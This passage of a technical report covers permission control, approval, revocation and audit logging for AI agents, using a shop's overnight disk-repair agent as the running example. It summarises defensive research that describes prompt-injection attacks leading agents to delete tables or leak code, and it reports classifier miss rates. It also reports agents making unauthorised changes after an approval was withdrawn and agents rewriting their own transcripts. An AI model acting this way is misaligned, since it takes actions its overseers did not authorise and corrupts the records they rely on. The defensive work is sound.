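where *P*′ is the proposed policy. If this holds, the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it at once. Otherwise the new policy would permit at least one call that the old one blocked, and Progent asks for approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but never grow without approval, even if an attacker has fooled the model that drafts the policy.

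The first policy might allow the disk agent to look at directories, table sizes and logs. When the agent finds that the archive has grown, the model proposes adding `delete_archive_rows`. After the agent reads the customer's delivery note in the log, the model might also propose adding `drop_table`. The solver treats both changes identically, as expansions. It can prove that a change adds a permission, but not whether the job requires that permission, so a person or another rule still has to decide.

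Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent in AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent in ASB. In these tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, served as the agent and also wrote the policies. The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

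The policy that the model drafted at the start cut successful attacks in AgentDojo to 2.5 percent, even without later changes, so most of the protection came from a decision made before the agent read anything an attacker could have written. Shi and colleagues explain this by noting that many of the requests state their goals clearly. "Free some space on the orders disk" is much less specific than a request to pay a particular bill, so the model's first policy for the disk agent would probably be too narrow or too broad.

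The same caution applies to the approval burden. Only 6 percent of policy updates in AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, but the researchers had allowed harmless read-only tools for every task in advance. An operations agent that discovers its steps as it goes would presumably ask for approval more often.

Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. If an injected instruction causes the disk agent to delete 50,000 old rows that the shop wanted to keep for a tax audit, the call satisfies every rule above.

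### AC4A and permissions for web pages

Progent's rules refer to particular tools. If the disk agent can delete archive rows through a tool and also through an administrative web page, somebody has to write a separate restriction for each, and Progent can't enforce the second because it doesn't cover graphical interfaces. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead, so one permission covers both routes.

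An AC4A permission combines a resource with an action such as read, write or create. Applications arrange their resources in a hierarchy. A calendar might use years, months and days, and permission for a month covers each of its days. The orders archive could work the same way, with a permission to delete from `Table(order_archive)::Year(2018)`.

When the agent makes a call or acts on a web page, the application works out which permissions the action needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted. Suppose the agent wants to delete three years of rows and has permission for two:

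| Step | Still needed |
|---|---|
| Request to delete rows from 2017, 2018 and 2019 | 2017, 2018, 2019 |
| Subtract the permission for 2017 | 2018, 2019 |
| Subtract the permission for 2018 | 2019 |

Something remains at the end, so AC4A refuses the request.

Each application supplies its own subtraction function, and the safety of the check depends on it. A function that leaves too much in the remainder blocks legitimate work. Sharma and Grossman call the check sound as long as the remainder never includes anything outside the original request. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned an empty remainder would satisfy it and allow every request. The remainder must also include every requested resource that the grants don't cover.

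AC4A's two case studies are a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The booking is a useful demonstration because it combines several unrelated services. But two case studies can't establish how many ordinary tasks the permissions would block. AC4A also requires somebody to describe the resources of every application and web page the agent uses.

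AC4A also leaves some information open to inference. An agent allowed to see only this week's calendar may find an event marked "weekly" and infer that it will also happen next week.

### SEAgent and sequences of calls

SEAgent applies mandatory access control to agents and their tools. On most computers, a file's owner decides who may use it. Under mandatory access control, the organisation sets rules that neither owners nor users can override.

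According to Zhou and Zhang, SEAgent matches patterns in a graph of agent interactions, so it can take earlier events into account when deciding whether to allow a call. The shop could, for example, forbid any path from the `customers` table to a public fault report, including one through a sub-agent. Progent and AC4A would check the read and the report separately and might allow both.

Zhou and Zhang note that methods like SEAgent can enforce a rule across several calls only when the monitor observes all of those calls. If a sub-agent copies the customer data with a program that the monitor doesn't cover, the copy is missing from the graph and the forbidden path never appears. SEAgent therefore needs the same closed network routes as a session broker, and its rules must describe the tools correctly.

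### Whether tight permissions make agents useless

An agent that stops at every unforeseen step is little help overnight, when there may be no one to approve the step. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that least privilege makes tasks harder for an agent to complete because it takes away access that would help.

Shi and colleagues' comparison suggests that the damage depends largely on how crude the restriction is. One defence they tested asks a model to choose the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest. Agents completed fewer tasks with this defence than with Progent, and more attacks succeeded, because it must either block a tool completely or allow it with any arguments. When Progent could revise its policy during the task, agents completed more tasks and fewer attacks succeeded than with a policy fixed at the start. In their tests without attacks, Progent reduced the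 number of completed tasks only slightly or not at all across several agent models.

The objection therefore holds for permissions that are coarse or never change, but it is much weaker against rules that restrict tool arguments and adapt to the task. However, the evidence comes from office-style tasks with a ready-made set of tools. Repairing an unfamiliar fault at night is a harder test, and the shop can lose its morning orders if an action is refused.

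Past usage is a poor guide to how much privilege an agent needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that many agents in the 544 scenarios mentioned earlier chose a more powerful tool than necessary. If the shop granted the disk agent every privilege it used last month, the agent would keep any it hadn't needed.

It makes more sense to replay old disk alerts on a copy of the system with narrower permissions, and to record which repairs fail and which unneeded permissions remain. Zhou and Zhang argue that research should measure both too. An agent that behaved perfectly in a test may still have had permission to empty the orders table.

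### Showing the agent what privilege costs

Progent, AC4A and SEAgent all intervene after the agent has chosen an action. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Simon Parkinson, Zhipeng Wang and Mustafa Mustafa, October 2026) proposes that privilege should affect the choice itself. The planner, usually the language model that selects the next action, would be given information in advance about how much privilege each option requires, so it would no longer rate a read-only tool and a more powerful alternative as equally good.

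In this design, an agent always has a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an outer limit, and within that limit the agent can borrow further permissions, each of which uses up a budget by the minute. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

cost per minute = *s* × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions), with *s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

The weights are the 1, 3 and 9 used above. φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. One such combination, from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for changing things or sending them out. A session with one of the three has φ = 1/3 and *s* = 1.5. With two, *s* rises to 3, and the system always refuses the third.

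Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has read public issues, which count as untrusted input. Read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, because writing also brings the session closer to the forbidden combination. Over a 20-minute session, an agent that adds write access for only the last six minutes uses 93 units, while one that takes both permissions from the start uses 240.

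In a second example, an attacker injects an instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent reads eight private repositories before reaching its limit. It can't publish any of them, because the session already combines untrusted input with sensitive data. Giving back the read permission doesn't help the attacker, since the private code is still in the agent's context and the system continues to count it.

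Both examples come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to make the behaviour easy to see, so they provide no evidence about real agents. Parkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that visible prices add no guarantee of their own. The ban on the combination stopped the publication, and it would have done so even if the agent had ignored every price. It is not yet known whether language models respond to such prices. To find out, the researchers propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices without a limit, and agents with an enforced budget.

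The ban on combinations would stop the disk agent's repair if the agent read untrusted text, read personal data and changed the database in one session. The logs contain customers' text, which is untrusted. The archive rows contain personal data, and deleting them changes the database. If the agent deletes the rows with `delete_archive_rows` and receives only row counts, it never reads the personal data and can finish the job.

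### Who writes the policy

Each of these systems enforces a policy that somebody had to write. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It also warns that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the limits. Progent's May 2026 version addresses this second problem only if somebody reviews the policy expansions. With automatic approval, a fooled model can still widen the policy.

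Researchers have tried deriving policies from several sources. ShieldAgent extracts rules from an organisation's written policies, Conseca uses context the designer has marked as trusted, and MiniScope selects the permissions that a proposed plan requires. MiniScope's approach fits agents well because the permissions follow the steps the agent has chosen, but a bad plan will also be given the permissions it requires.

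Drafting the policy from the user's request is risky when the user is malicious. Progent assumes that the request is honest. The joint guidance that CISA and five partner agencies released on 1 May 2026 describes a case in which an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access and deletes the logs, which the insider is not permitted to do. A model that drafted the policy from that request might well list log deletion as part of the task.

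Progent checks each call against a fixed policy from the organisation before it checks the drafted one. If the fixed policy forbids a call, the drafted policy can't permit it. If the fixed policy doesn't mention the call, the drafted policy applies, so the organisation has to think of each prohibition in advance. Calls that the fixed policy explicitly allows skip the drafted policy. A blanket permission for "harmless" reading is therefore riskier than it sounds, because no task-specific rule can narrow it.

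The shop could sensibly have the database team write the lasting prohibitions and design the tools, then let a model draft a narrower policy for each job within those limits. A poor draft could then make a repair fail or allow more access than the job needs, but it couldn't grant access to the orders table. Microsoft's advice on roles is consistent with this arrangement. It recommends building roles around small tasks instead of teams, with separate roles or tools for reading and writing, a named owner for each agent, and a new approval whenever the workflow changes materially.

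The agent must not be able to edit the result of a permission check. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four enforce file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code can therefore tamper with the check.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) treats privilege as a main source of risk because an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. The guidance came from cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

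In one of their scenarios, a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time. In another scenario, a customer support agent keeps relying on permission checks made at start-up, and an attacker uses those old decisions to reach account functions that should have required a new check.

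The recommendations follow from these scenarios, which are illustrations rather than reported incidents. The agencies want organisations to limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and times a task needs, adjust them for each sub-task, and have a central service check every request. They also advise separating agents that read from agents that act, preventing agents from changing their own privileges, and automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

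The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further than the researchers by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Measuring the orders disk and compressing old logs could meet that standard, but deleting archive rows probably wouldn't. The agencies say that deleting critical records calls for human approval.

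They also suggest looking for simpler solutions to repetitive work. The shop could have a fixed script delete expired archive rows every night. The disk agent could then work without the right to delete rows.

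## Temporary access, approval and revocation

Suppose the disk agent needs permission to delete archive rows on two nights a year. If it holds that permission all year, it has standing privilege, which is permission that exists whether or not a task needs it. With just-in-time access, the agent gets the permission when a task needs it and loses it soon afterwards.

### From request to expiry

For the full disk, the sequence might run like this:

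1. Request. By 02:12, the disk agent has traced the problem to old archive rows. It asks for permission to delete rows older than seven years from `order_archive`, gives the number of the disk alert, and asks for 15 minutes.
2. Decision. A policy service checks that the alert is still open and that the shop lets this agent hold the permission at all. It then approves the request, refuses it or sends it to Huber.
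3. Grant. The token server issues a token that contains the permission and expires at 02:27.
4. Use. The agent calls `delete_archive_rows`, and the database gateway checks the token on every call.
5. Expiry. At 02:27, the gateway stops accepting the token.

According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, privileged access management (PAM) products already approve requests for access automatically, send them to a human for approval or refuse them, depending on the role or the sensitivity of the access. NIST notes that just-in-time access is still far from universal.

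Letting a temporary password expire does not always end sessions that are already open. PostgreSQL, for example, checks a password's expiry date only at login. An agent that connects directly with a temporary password can therefore keep deleting rows after the password expires, unless somebody closes the connection or revokes the permission inside the database.

A job can also end before its grant does. If the agent finishes at 02:15, it can still delete rows for another 12 minutes, even though it no longer needs to. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes PORTICO, which addresses this "lingering authority" by withdrawing an agent's tokens as soon as a subtask is complete. A manipulated agent might never report that it has finished, so it is safer to revoke access when the disk alert closes.

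### What a 15-minute grant permits

The number of actions an operator can take during a grant is their speed multiplied by the grant's duration. At one action a second, a 15-minute grant allows time for 900 actions.

| Operator | Actions in 15 minutes | Actions in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Person, one command every 30 seconds | 30 | 2 |
| Agent, one action a second | 900 | 60 |
| Ten sub-agents, one action a second each | 9,000 | 600 |

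Short expiry mainly protects against later reuse of a leaked token. An agent that goes wrong during the job has probably done its damage before the grant expires, because even a one-minute grant allows it 60 actions, and emptying a table takes only one.

When access is limited by number of operations instead of by time, an agent's speed doesn't affect how many operations it can perform. *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, by Parakhin (2026) of Okta, compares four ways to make a revocation take effect on an agent that makes 100 calls per unit of simulated time.

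| How the agent loses access | Upper limit on calls after revocation | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The server notifies every holder at once | speed × network delay | 500 |
| The system checks during use, after a delay | speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| The credential expires after 60 time units | speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The credential works for 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

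The simulation largely reproduces the formulas, so it isn't evidence about real systems, but the arithmetic is sound. Limiting the number of calls doesn't limit the harm each call can do, so the shop also needs its brokers' limit on the total number of rows for the whole task.

### When the facts change after an approval

Suppose the agent finds old text logs on the Linux host and asks Huber for permission to delete everything in `/var/log/orders/old`. The path is a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location, and at 02:12 it points to the logs for 2023. Huber approves, but a minute later a maintenance script repoints the link to this year's payment logs. The agent then runs the command exactly as approved and deletes the payment logs.

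The agent could also change the path in its request after she has approved it, or she could withdraw the approval while the agent is still preparing the command. In each case, the result of a check at 02:12 is correct at the time but no longer applies by 02:13.

Vendors have already had to fix faults of this kind. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, one approval to run a script still held after the script's contents had changed. In the other 12, nothing changed between approval and execution, but the approval didn't match what the agent executed. For example, Cursor displayed a command without some of its arguments, and OpenClaw treated a permanent approval for one exact command as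 covering the same program with different arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere.

### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority at the moment when the change becomes permanent. A change may go ahead only if at least one approval meets five conditions at that moment:

| Condition | For the log deletion |
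|---|---|
| Grant | Huber's approval is still in force and covers this exact deletion |
| Premises | The path still leads to the logs for 2023 |
| Dependencies | Any step that has to come first, such as a backup, has finished |
| Binding | The files and arguments in the request are the ones she approved |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this job or replaced it with another |

If *C* is the set of available approvals, the rule is:

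authorised ⇔ there is a *J* in *C* that meets all five conditions now

A single approval has to meet all five conditions. Suppose that after the link changes, a colleague approves deleting the payment logs and then withdraws that approval. Huber's approval is still in force, and the colleague's withdrawn approval correctly describes where the path now leads. A program that checked each condition separately could rely on Huber's approval for being in force and the colleague's for the current path, and delete the payment logs even though nobody still wants them deleted. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, prevents this by requiring every piece of evidence to include a reference to the approval it belongs to.

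The check and the change must also happen as one indivisible step, or the facts can change between them. A database can do both inside one transaction. On the Linux host, the deletion tool could open the directory once, confirm that it is the approved one, and delete the files through that open handle. Repointing the link afterwards would have no effect.

If the approval and the data belong to different services, no single transaction covers both, so the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permission for the exact change that expires after a short time. The database uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the deletion. The reservation can outlive the approval, however. If it lasts ten seconds, the agent may still delete rows for up to ten seconds after Huber withdraws her approval, plus a small allowance for clock differences between the two services.

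### What agents did when an approval disappeared

In the main experiment, five models worked through 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as a write to a ticket system. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. For runs in which the service didn't check the approval, the table counts how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

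| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked many requests. A notice worked very well with the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 12. Neither the notice nor the tool helps if the approval ends after the agent's last check, so the service still has to check the approval itself.

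In a second test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed real bugs and tried to publish the code to production after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. When nothing checked the approval, all 12 publications went through. The code passed its tests every time, so a quality check would not have detected a problem. CommitGate blocked all 12. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test environment for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed.

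LangChain, a framework for building agents, pauses for human approval and then resumes without checking whether anything has changed. In 23 runs, this let through 28 unauthorised writes. CommitGate refused all of them in matching runs, but this result is partly circular because the researcher scored the runs with the same rule that CommitGate applies. The results are better evidence of what happens without a check than of how CommitGate would perform with a badly written policy.

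CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. Contention is a bigger problem than this delay. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one in 16 attempts succeeded, because the first write changed the version that all the other approvals referred to. If the shop tied each approval to the current version of the whole archive table, simultaneous deletion calls would invalidate one another in the same way. The premise should therefore include only facts that matter, such as the age of the rows.

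### What the approver needs to see

These checks establish that the executed action is the approved one. They don't help if Huber approved something harmful because the prompt gave her too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command and not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

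Even a clear description of one action may hide the problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, but sending it breaks the instruction. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what reviewers need in order to notice. They showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, through one of four interfaces:

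| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, but the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

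For the log deletion, the shop could put these ideas into a prompt like this:

```
Task      Free space on the orders disk
Limit     Keep all payment logs
Action    Delete 212 files (38 GB) in /var/log/orders/old
Leads to  /data/logs/2023, checked at 02:12:40
Undo      Not possible: no backup holds these files
```

The system should take these facts from the host and the original instructions, not from the agent's account, which an injected instruction could distort. It should also store a hash of the exact operation with Huber's approval, so the tool can refuse anything different. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether people can recover from an action, as the last line does here.

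### Automatic consent

A good approval prompt takes about half a minute to read properly, so an agent that asks at every step encourages people to approve without thinking, which NIST warns about. NIST compares this to attackers sending login requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one to make the requests stop.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent by August. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected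 it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, but the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Users also create permanent rules to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had added a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish, so a product shouldn't treat it as consent to the same action in future. Users who see fewer prompts may still supervise the agent closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched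 on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Auto mode and its error rates

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model replaces the person at most approval prompts. Claude Code automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the project, which the user can reverse through version control. A classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Its fast first stage decides yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged.

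The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and an instruction hidden in a log file doesn't reach it directly. But without the explanations and results, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a value came from, such as the name of a job that the agent wants to cancel.

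Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real ones) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. Asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history, and asking it to "free some space on the orders disk" doesn't authorise it to delete archive rows.

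In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had caught. Anthropic reported these results for its own product, and the commands were deliberately obvious. The results are good evidence that auto mode is better than approving commands inattentively, but not that it is better than careful review. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include deletions from the orders database.

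After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if it is running unattended. Stopping is a safe default for an overnight agent, provided someone finds out in time to deal with urgent problems, such as a disk filling up.

### Approving actions, plans or classes of risk

An organisation can reduce the number of prompts by changing what a person approves.

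| What Huber approves | Advantage | Problem for the disk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | She can check the exact command and target | Dozens of prompts, most of them trivial |
| A plan | She judges the whole repair once | The agent can't write a plan until it has found the cause |
| Only actions above a certain risk | Routine work continues without her | Somebody has to classify the risks correctly |

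People seem to take plans more seriously than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual requests. The comparison isn't exact, since users may reject a safe plan because they want a different solution. An approved plan also has to limit what the agent can do. If Huber approves "compress the 2023 logs", the agent should receive permission for those files and need a new approval for anything else.

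*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that screening by risk is the only approach claimed to combine few approval prompts with strong security. In May, the paper reported that no product in use had adopted it. Auto mode, which became a default three months later, comes close to this approach, but its miss rate shows that it still does not fully achieve both aims.

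The disk agent could use all of these at different stages. It could measure directories and table sizes without asking, then propose one repair plan with exact targets. Huber would approve the plan, and the system would wake her again only for a departure from the plan or an irreversible deletion.

### Withdrawing access before it expires

At 02:16, Huber notices that the agent is deleting the wrong year's rows and cancels the job. Cancelling the grant stops the token server from issuing new tokens, but the agent still holds one that is valid until 02:27. Many gateways check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. A gateway can instead check every token with the server, but this delays each call and makes the gateway dependent on the server. Alternatively, the server can send the gateways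 a list of cancelled tokens, which takes effect when it arrives.

Stopping the token may not stop the work. Long-running agents leave behind queued jobs, scheduled tasks and sub-agents, as Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain. Each confirmation that Huber receives covers only part of this:

| Confirmation | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The MCP server has accepted the cancellation | Work already under way finishes, because the protocol treats cancellation as a request |
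| The disk agent's process has ended | Sub-agents and queued jobs continue |
| The token server has revoked the token | Other tokens derived from it still work, and targets complete requests they have already accepted |

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that starts from the original authorisation and first prevents anyone from creating new permissions under it. Every target system then installs a barrier that refuses later changes that depend on the authorisation, and reports which changes it accepted before the barrier. Finally, a coordinator accounts for messages still travelling between systems, such as a deletion job that has left one queue but not reached the next. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a system that fails to answer counts as indeterminate, not as stopped.

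In tests, a job scheduled before the shutdown still took effect when the researchers only cancelled the task, and when they withdrew the authorisation without installing barriers. The job failed once the barriers were in place. The researchers used their own software for these tests, not real cloud providers. The procedure also needs a complete list of the systems involved, which is likely to be the hard part in practice.

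A sub-agent may have more than one source of authority. Suppose the log sub-agent works for both the disk agent and a backup agent. Shutting it down because Huber cancelled the disk job would also interrupt the backup. But if it keeps running, it might finish the cancelled deletions under the backup agent's authority. *VERA* (2026) addresses the first problem by revoking only a single link between two agents, which preserves authority from other links. For the second, Zhu and Wang require the sub-agent to switch explicitly to an authorisation that covers its remaining work and doesn't rely on the cancelled one.

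### Changes that revocation can't undo

Revoking an agent's access prevents future actions but does not undo past ones. Database rows that the agent has already deleted stay deleted, and it can delete more until somebody notices and revokes its access.

| Action | Can the shop reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Compress old logs | Yes, by decompressing them |
| Delete archive rows | Before the transaction commits, yes; afterwards, only from a backup |
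| Enlarge the cloud disk | Often not directly, since many providers don't let customers shrink a disk |
| Read customer records | No, the data remain in the agent's context |
| Send customer records to an outside service | No |

Approval should be strictest where reversal is impossible, but the shop can also make some actions reversible. The agent could copy the old archive rows to cheaper storage on a different disk, check that the copy is complete, and only then delete the originals. Moving the rows to another table on the same disk would free no space. Copying first takes longer than a plain deletion, but there is usually time for it when a disk is 92 percent full at two in the morning.

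## Recording agent sessions

Suppose the shop's accountants discover in December that the disk agent deleted archive rows they needed for a tax audit. An investigator has to find out which rows the agent deleted, who authorised the deletion and what led the agent to it. How much she can establish depends on what the shop recorded on the night of the deletion and which programs wrote the records.

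### Video, terminal text, command logs and structured events

PAM products often record an administrator's screen or terminal for a reviewer to play back. Organisations can also log the commands that ran, or record each action as a structured event, which is an entry that always has the same named fields.

| Format | What it captures | How easy it is to search | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
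| Screen video | Everything on the display | Hard: somebody has to watch it, or software has to read text from images | Work done without a display, and the effect behind a button |
| Terminal text | Typed commands and printed output, with their timing | By word | Anything a script does without printing it |
| Command log | Each program that starts, with its arguments and account | By program, account or time | Output, and changes made inside a running program |
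| Structured events | Tool, arguments, decision and result in separate fields | By any field | Actions that bypass the recording component, and details without a field |

If the disk agent runs `python3 cleanup.py` on the Linux host, the terminal text contains that line and whatever the script prints, which may be nothing. The operating system's command log lists Python and any other program the script starts. It doesn't list the files the script deletes directly, unless an administrator has turned on logging of file deletions. A recorder that covers only interactive terminals can miss an agent's work completely, since agents usually send single SSH commands.

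Agents produce so many actions that searching matters more than playback. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compared structured queries with text searches on artificial agent workloads. Every result of the structured queries was relevant. With text search, about one result in 77 was relevant in searches for the decisions of an automatic safety check, and about one in 13 in searches for delegation between agents. The structured queries matched fields the researchers had designed themselves, so the advantage would be smaller for a question nobody had anticipated.

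Recordings of graphical work still need images, because a click's position means little without the screen it landed on. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests storing a hash of each screenshot along with a list of the buttons and fields that software detects in it, and linking every click to the element it hit. The organisation also has to keep the screenshots themselves, because it can often recover lost output by running a command again but can't recreate a past screen.

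### One deletion in three records

An agent's transcript is the most detailed account of its work, but the agent's own software writes it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents and found that they keep their transcripts in files their own tools can modify. Two of the agents rewrote their transcripts when they ran with permission checks switched off. All three loaded a forged entry as if the user had written it when they resumed a session, so such an entry can mislead the agent as well as an investigator.

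The broker's recording comes from a program the agent doesn't control. It shows what the agent requested and what the policy decided, but not always what the target system did. The target's own log shows the effect but usually not the reason. An investigator needs all of these records, joined by the task identifier. For one call that deletes 50,000 rows, they might contain:

```
Agent's transcript, task disk-1112-41c9
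  02:14:08  call    delete_archive_rows
                    older_than=2019-11-12  max_rows=50000
  02:14:11  result  50000 rows deleted

Broker's recording, task disk-1112-41c9, session s-103
  02:14:08  agent=disk_agent_7f3a  for=jhuber
            delete_archive_rows  older_than=2019-11-12  max_rows=50000
            decision=allow  approval=ap-2212

Database log, task disk-1112-41c9
  02:14:09  user=disk_agent_7f3a  DELETE FROM order_archive ...
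            rows=50000
```

The transcript also shows what the agent had read before the call, including the customer's delivery note. The broker's recording links the call to Judith Huber and to an approval. The database log confirms that the deletion ran.

The gateway opens the database connection, so it can put the task identifier in PostgreSQL's application-name field, and the database can copy the identifier into its log. Matching the records by time alone would be unreliable, because the machines' clocks may differ and several agents may delete rows in the same second. PostgreSQL's ordinary log omits the number of affected rows, but the pgAudit extension can add it. The investigator also has to check that the transaction committed, since the database can log a deletion and then roll it back.

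### What a disagreement means

When the records don't match, the pattern narrows down the possible causes.

| Transcript | Broker | Database | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | Deletion | Deletion | The agent's software lost the entry, somebody altered the transcript, or another program used the agent's access |
| Deletion | No entry | Deletion | The request reached the database by a route around the broker, or the broker failed to record it |
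| Deletion | Deletion | No entry | The database refused the request or rolled it back, or its log is incomplete |
| Deletion | No entry | No entry | The call failed before it reached the broker, or the transcript is false |
| `order_archive` | `order_archive` | `orders` | The tool changed the wrong table |

Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, reduces the comparison to two sets. *D* is the set of changes that really occurred and *S* is the set of successful changes in the audit log, with repeated changes counted separately:

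*D* \ *S* = changes without a record

*S* \ *D* = records without a change

If neither difference is empty, the agent may have had approval to change one target but changed another. Metere's paper promotes his own software, but any organisation can make this comparison with its own logs. The comparison can't detect data theft, because reading a table doesn't change anything.

Innocent faults can produce the same patterns as an attack. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent and kept a separate log of the messages between the agent's software and the model. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the agent's record lacked tool calls that the model had made. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked complete.

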